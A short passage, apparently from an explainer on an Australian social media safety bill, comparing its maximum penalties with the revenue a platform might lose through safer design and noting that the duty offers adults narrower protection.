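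The penalties could make these duties worth obeying even where they reduce engagement. GeekRadar gives the maximum as A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If Australia provides 2% of a company's revenue and a safer design reduces that share by a fifth, the company loses 0.4% of its worldwide revenue. That is less than a tenth of the maximum penalty, though a court would decide the actual amount. Adults have less protection because the core of the duty concerns "seriously harmful and illegal content", as the minister put it in a quote in The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026). The duty probably doesn't cover a feed of harmless clips that keeps an adult up until midnight.
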